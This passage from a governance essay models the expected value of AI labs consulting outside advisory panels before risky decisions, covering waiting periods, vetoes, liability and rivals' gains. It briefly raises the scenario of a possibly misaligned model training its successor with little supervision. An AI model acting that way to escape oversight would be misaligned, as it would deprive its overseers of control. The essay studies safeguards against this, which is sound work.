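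Correct warnings add 0.05 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 30 on average, and false alarms subtract 0.95 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.8. Both matter only if the lab heeds the panel, so h multiplies the difference, 26.2. The review and the risk of a leak subtract 5 + 2 = 7 whether or not the lab listens. With these numbers, V = 26.2h − 7. A lab that always heeds its panel gains 19.2 per decision, but one that heeds it less than about 27% of the time would do better without a panel.

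Only advice that would change the plan should count towards h. A lab that follows its panel only when the panel agrees with management has an h of zero. The danger that remains after the lab's own checks is p, and s is the chance that the panel finds what the staff missed. If the advisers read the same reassuring transcripts as the staff, s might be only 0.2, and V would be slightly negative even if the lab always followed the panel's advice.

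The result also depends heavily on p.

| Chance that the action is dangerous | V if the lab always heeds the panel | V if it heeds the panel half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −5.0 | −6.0 |
| 2% | 1.1 | −3.0 |
| 5% | 19.2 | 6.1 |
| 10% | 49.4 | 21.2 |

The panel is worth consulting when the danger is above about 1.8% if the lab always follows its advice, and above about 3% if the lab follows it half the time. Many product updates would probably fall below both figures, which is another argument for a short list of compulsory consultations.

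Suppose each day of review lowers V by 2.5, so a two-day review lowers it by 5. If the lab always heeds the panel, the review could last almost ten days before the delay outweighed the benefit. If the lab heeds the panel half the time, the limit is between four and five days. A two-week review would lower V by 35, leaving it at −10.8 at best.

L is the least certain number, because nobody knows how large the loss from a catastrophe would be. If L were 100,000, a panel whose advice the lab always followed would be worth consulting about a danger with a probability of only 1 in 5,000. The lab would also bear only part of that loss, but nearly all of the harm from delay. In the original example, if the lab counted only the tenth of L that it would bear itself, it would gain 3 from correct warnings and lose 3.8 from false alarms. V would then be negative however often the lab listened. A lab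 that considers only its own interests may therefore reject a panel that would benefit everyone else.

### The wait that Anthropic has accepted

A proposal from Anthropic's chief executive gives some idea of how much delay a lab might tolerate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies need to slow down enough to make it safe. His principles for a new law include a waiting period during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him suggesting "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a government agency could lengthen.

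Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to competition and pressure from investors, though Amodei says the company may extend it. The company also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Its shares were up about 8% early on the day it announced both delays, which is weak evidence but suggests that investors didn't panic.

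A two-day review would take a seventh of Anthropic's wait and about 3% of a 60-day one. If the panel worked during the wait, the review would add no delay, and d would fall to little more than the advisers' fees. With d at 0.5, consulting the panel would be worthwhile even if the lab followed its advice only 10% of the time.

The panel would also have better evidence. According to *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic's staff may still use the new model for safety and security work during the 14 days. They could run week-long tests, which the 24-hour check of Mythos Preview was too short to include, and give the panel the results on about the tenth day. But the wait applies only to research aimed at making future models more capable, so a review could still delay other uses, such as running the lab's own computer systems.

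A pause prevents harm only if someone uses it to find the problem and fix it. If the lab paused before every such decision, at a loss of 20 each time, and this always happened when there was a danger, the average gain would be 50 − 19 = 31, compared with 19.2 from a panel. With these numbers, pausing without a panel is better only if the staff would find and fix the problem in more than about three-quarters of dangerous cases. Staff who have already cleared the model are unlikely to do that well without someone to challenge them, so a lab should combine the pause with a panel.

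### From private advice to a veto

A lab can raise h by promising in advance to give the panel's advice some force. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Form of advice | What the lab must do | How it can still go ahead | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Receive it | Ignore it | Few people would know that the lab had ignored a warning |
| Required written reply | Answer the panel before acting | Give its reasons, even poor ones | Managers may write a reply without reconsidering the plan |
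| Automatic hold | Wait until the panel reports or a time limit expires | Overrule the panel after the report | A slow panel delays safe actions too |
| Veto | Obey | Use an agreed override, or break the contract | A few outsiders can block a good decision |

Private advice is the easiest for a lab to accept, and it may be enough for a chief executive who really wants a second opinion. Schuett and colleagues note that advisers whom management ignores could publish their decision or threaten to resign, and that employees and shareholders might then take up the cause. Such pressure is much weaker in a critical window, when confidentiality may prevent publication and there is little time to organise.

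Writing a required reply takes management perhaps an hour, and someone has to explain why the panel is wrong, which is harder than ignoring the panel. If the requirement raised h from 0.3 to 0.5, V in the example would rise from 0.9 to 6.1. The lab must send the reply before it acts, since an explanation afterwards can't change the decision.

An automatic hold gives the panel time to finish its work. It should last no more than perhaps three days, so that the panel can't block a plan by failing to report. There should also be an exception for emergencies in which waiting is dangerous, such as when the lab needs a new model to stop an attack on its systems. A director outside management should have to approve each use of that exception, because managers might otherwise claim false emergencies to avoid the hold.

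A veto is hard to create. Schuett and colleagues write that if a contract makes the panel's decisions binding, the worst legal consequence of breaking it is liability for breach of contract. A lab that expected to earn billions from a model might choose to pay the damages. The law may also limit how much power a company's directors can give away. In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board Schuett and colleagues knew of that could bind its company. It rules on online posts, which Meta can usually restore or remove later.

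Even an enforceable veto isn't always best, because the lab's managers may recognise some false alarms. Suppose that without a veto they would heed 90% of correct warnings but only 40% of false alarms. In the example, a veto would then be better only if the chance of danger was above about 4%. At 2%, leaving the decision with the managers would give a V of 2.2, compared with 1.1 for a veto. The 90% and 40% figures are generous to the managers, who want to go ahead and may dismiss a correct warning as easily as a false one.

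A hold followed by a written reply is therefore probably the best arrangement for most decisions on the lab's short list. For the most dangerous ones, such as letting a possibly misaligned model train its successor with little supervision, the lab could add a veto that its directors can override. Schuett and colleagues suggest letting directors override a decision by the same majority the advisers reached. If seven of nine advisers voted to stop, at least 78% of the directors would have to vote to continue.

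### Should the advice go to the chief executive, the board or the government?

A chief executive can act on advice within minutes and usually knows more about the model than the directors do. But the chief executive may also have promised investors a launch date, and can easily ignore unwelcome advice. The board can overrule the chief executive. Schuett and colleagues think advice to directors works best when there is a direct channel to a risk committee and the directors have the expertise and willingness to act. A board that cares mainly about profits may do no better than the chief executive. The panel should write to both at once, so the lab should arrange for a few directors to be available at short notice.

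Some critics would take the decision away from the company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Amodei himself wants the government to be able to block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk, and says a well-defined process should prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still rather have the government judge the risks than have companies judge their own.

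An official who had to make such a judgement would benefit from the panel's report. But if every report went to the government, managers might stop asking the panel difficult questions, and engineers might be more guarded with it. A reasonable compromise would be for the lab to notify a designated agency only when it overrules a warning of severe public harm. The notice should arrive before the lab acts, and the agency would need to protect it as carefully as the lab does.

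### Would rivals gain during the delay?

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called his company's six-week postponement "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A two-day panel review is much shorter, but a lab that consulted its panel ten times a year would spend 20 days on reviews unless some of them overlapped with other waits or tests.

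In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a computer model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how such delays might add up. They found that a 60-day wait for each new AI model would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The total exceeds a single wait because each new model has to wait in turn, but it is limited because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the ratio for the 14-day wait also held for a two-day review of each model, the total delay would be about five days.

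Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. He thinks the two-to-three-day figure is slightly too low. These estimates are very uncertain, and they don't confirm one another because they all come from the same group's modelling. But they suggest that a short review would seldom make a lab lose its lead unless a rival was only days behind.

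People also disagree about whether slower progress is harmful. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate, so he would count much of the delay as a benefit. Amodei worries that authoritarian states could build powerful AI first. Someone who thinks the nearest rival is much less careful has good reason to add the danger of falling behind to d, as Gordon Dean did in the hydrogen bomb debate. But managers who use this argument should show the panel how close the rival is. Otherwise, they could use it to avoid any review.

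One answer is to make every leading lab wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that competition can make AI's risks worse, and VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote him saying that only a law can ensure that every company complies. They also report David Sacks's objection that Amodei's plan is "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

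Sacks has a point about fixed costs. A panel needs vetting, insurance and regular briefings even in a quiet year, and a start-up with 20 employees could hardly afford one. But Parekh notes that Amodei's plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Kahn (2026) argues in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* that licensing does not necessarily lead to regulatory capture. A legal duty to consult a panel could apply to the same few frontier companies, and smaller ones that approached the frontier could share a panel. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those people can download and alter. A company's panel could do little about downloadable models after their release.

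The criticism is much weaker against a panel that a lab creates voluntarily. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September Sacks questioned why AI companies needed the government's approval to slow down. By that reasoning, a lab that wants outside advice should simply get it.

### Who is responsible if the advice is wrong?

After an accident, the chief executive could say the panel approved the plan, the advisers could say they only gave advice, and the directors could say they relied on both. Miranda Bogen, whom Rubio-Licht interviewed, wanted responsibilities clearly divided so that outside evaluation would not become "a checkbox exercise".

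The lab can reduce this problem by naming one executive who must sign each decision and give reasons in their own words. "The panel agreed" should not be an acceptable reason. A panel veto makes responsibility harder to assign, because the executive no longer fully controls the decision. That is another reason to give directors an override and record how each one votes.

A lab that fails to take reasonable care should remain liable for harm even if a panel approved its decision. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei making the same argument about companies that have complied with AI legislation. A court might treat the consultation as evidence of care, but it should also ask what the lab told its advisers and whether the lab met their conditions. Liability would also make the lab bear more of L, which would bring its interests closer to the public's.

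A lab may also consult a panel only to make a decision look better, much as it might adopt principles mainly for public relations, which Schuett and colleagues call "ethics washing." Management might ask for advice after it has told customers when the model will be ready, or keep an unwelcome letter secret, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with the Fermi report. It might also go ahead on grounds the advisers never considered, as the FDA did with aducanumab. In such cases h is close to zero, and the lab gets an unearned reputation for caution.

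The panel can make it harder for management to use its advice as cover by recording when the lab first consulted the panel and what the lab had already promised to others. Its members should be free to publish those dates even when the advice must stay secret. A member who resigns should also be free to say whether the lab had overruled the panel, without giving technical details. These rights wouldn't stop a determined management from misusing the panel, but they would make doing so riskier.

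### Could a panel make the staff less careful?

Staff may rely on the panel and check less thoroughly. That would raise p, which would make the panel look more valuable in the formula even though it had made the staff's checks worse. The right comparison is with how staff would have behaved without a panel.

In the original example, going ahead without a panel carries a 5% chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of 50. Suppose that creating a panel makes the staff less careful, which raises that chance. If the lab always heeds the panel, the benefit disappears once the chance reaches about 9.8%, but if the lab heeds it half the time, the benefit disappears at about 5.9%. A panel with modest influence could therefore do harm even if it made the staff only slightly less careful.

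Nobody has measured how large this effect would be at an AI lab, but the NRC staff's deference to the reactor safety committee is a reason for concern. Still, outside review can make people more careful, because few engineers want respected experts to find an obvious mistake in their work.

The lab can encourage staff to do the difficult work themselves by requiring them to finish and sign their own recommendation before the panel sees the evidence. The panel should then tell the directors how good the staff's work was and whether it agrees with their conclusion. If it finds that nobody ran a basic test, it should return the case without reviewing it, rather than run the test itself. This will sometimes delay the decision by a day, but otherwise staff would learn that they can leave such work to the panel.

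The lab should also count the serious problems that the staff missed and the panel found. If the count rises after the first year, the staff may be relying too much on the panel, or the models may have become harder to judge. To find out which, the directors could ask an embedded evaluator to repeat a few of the staff's checks.
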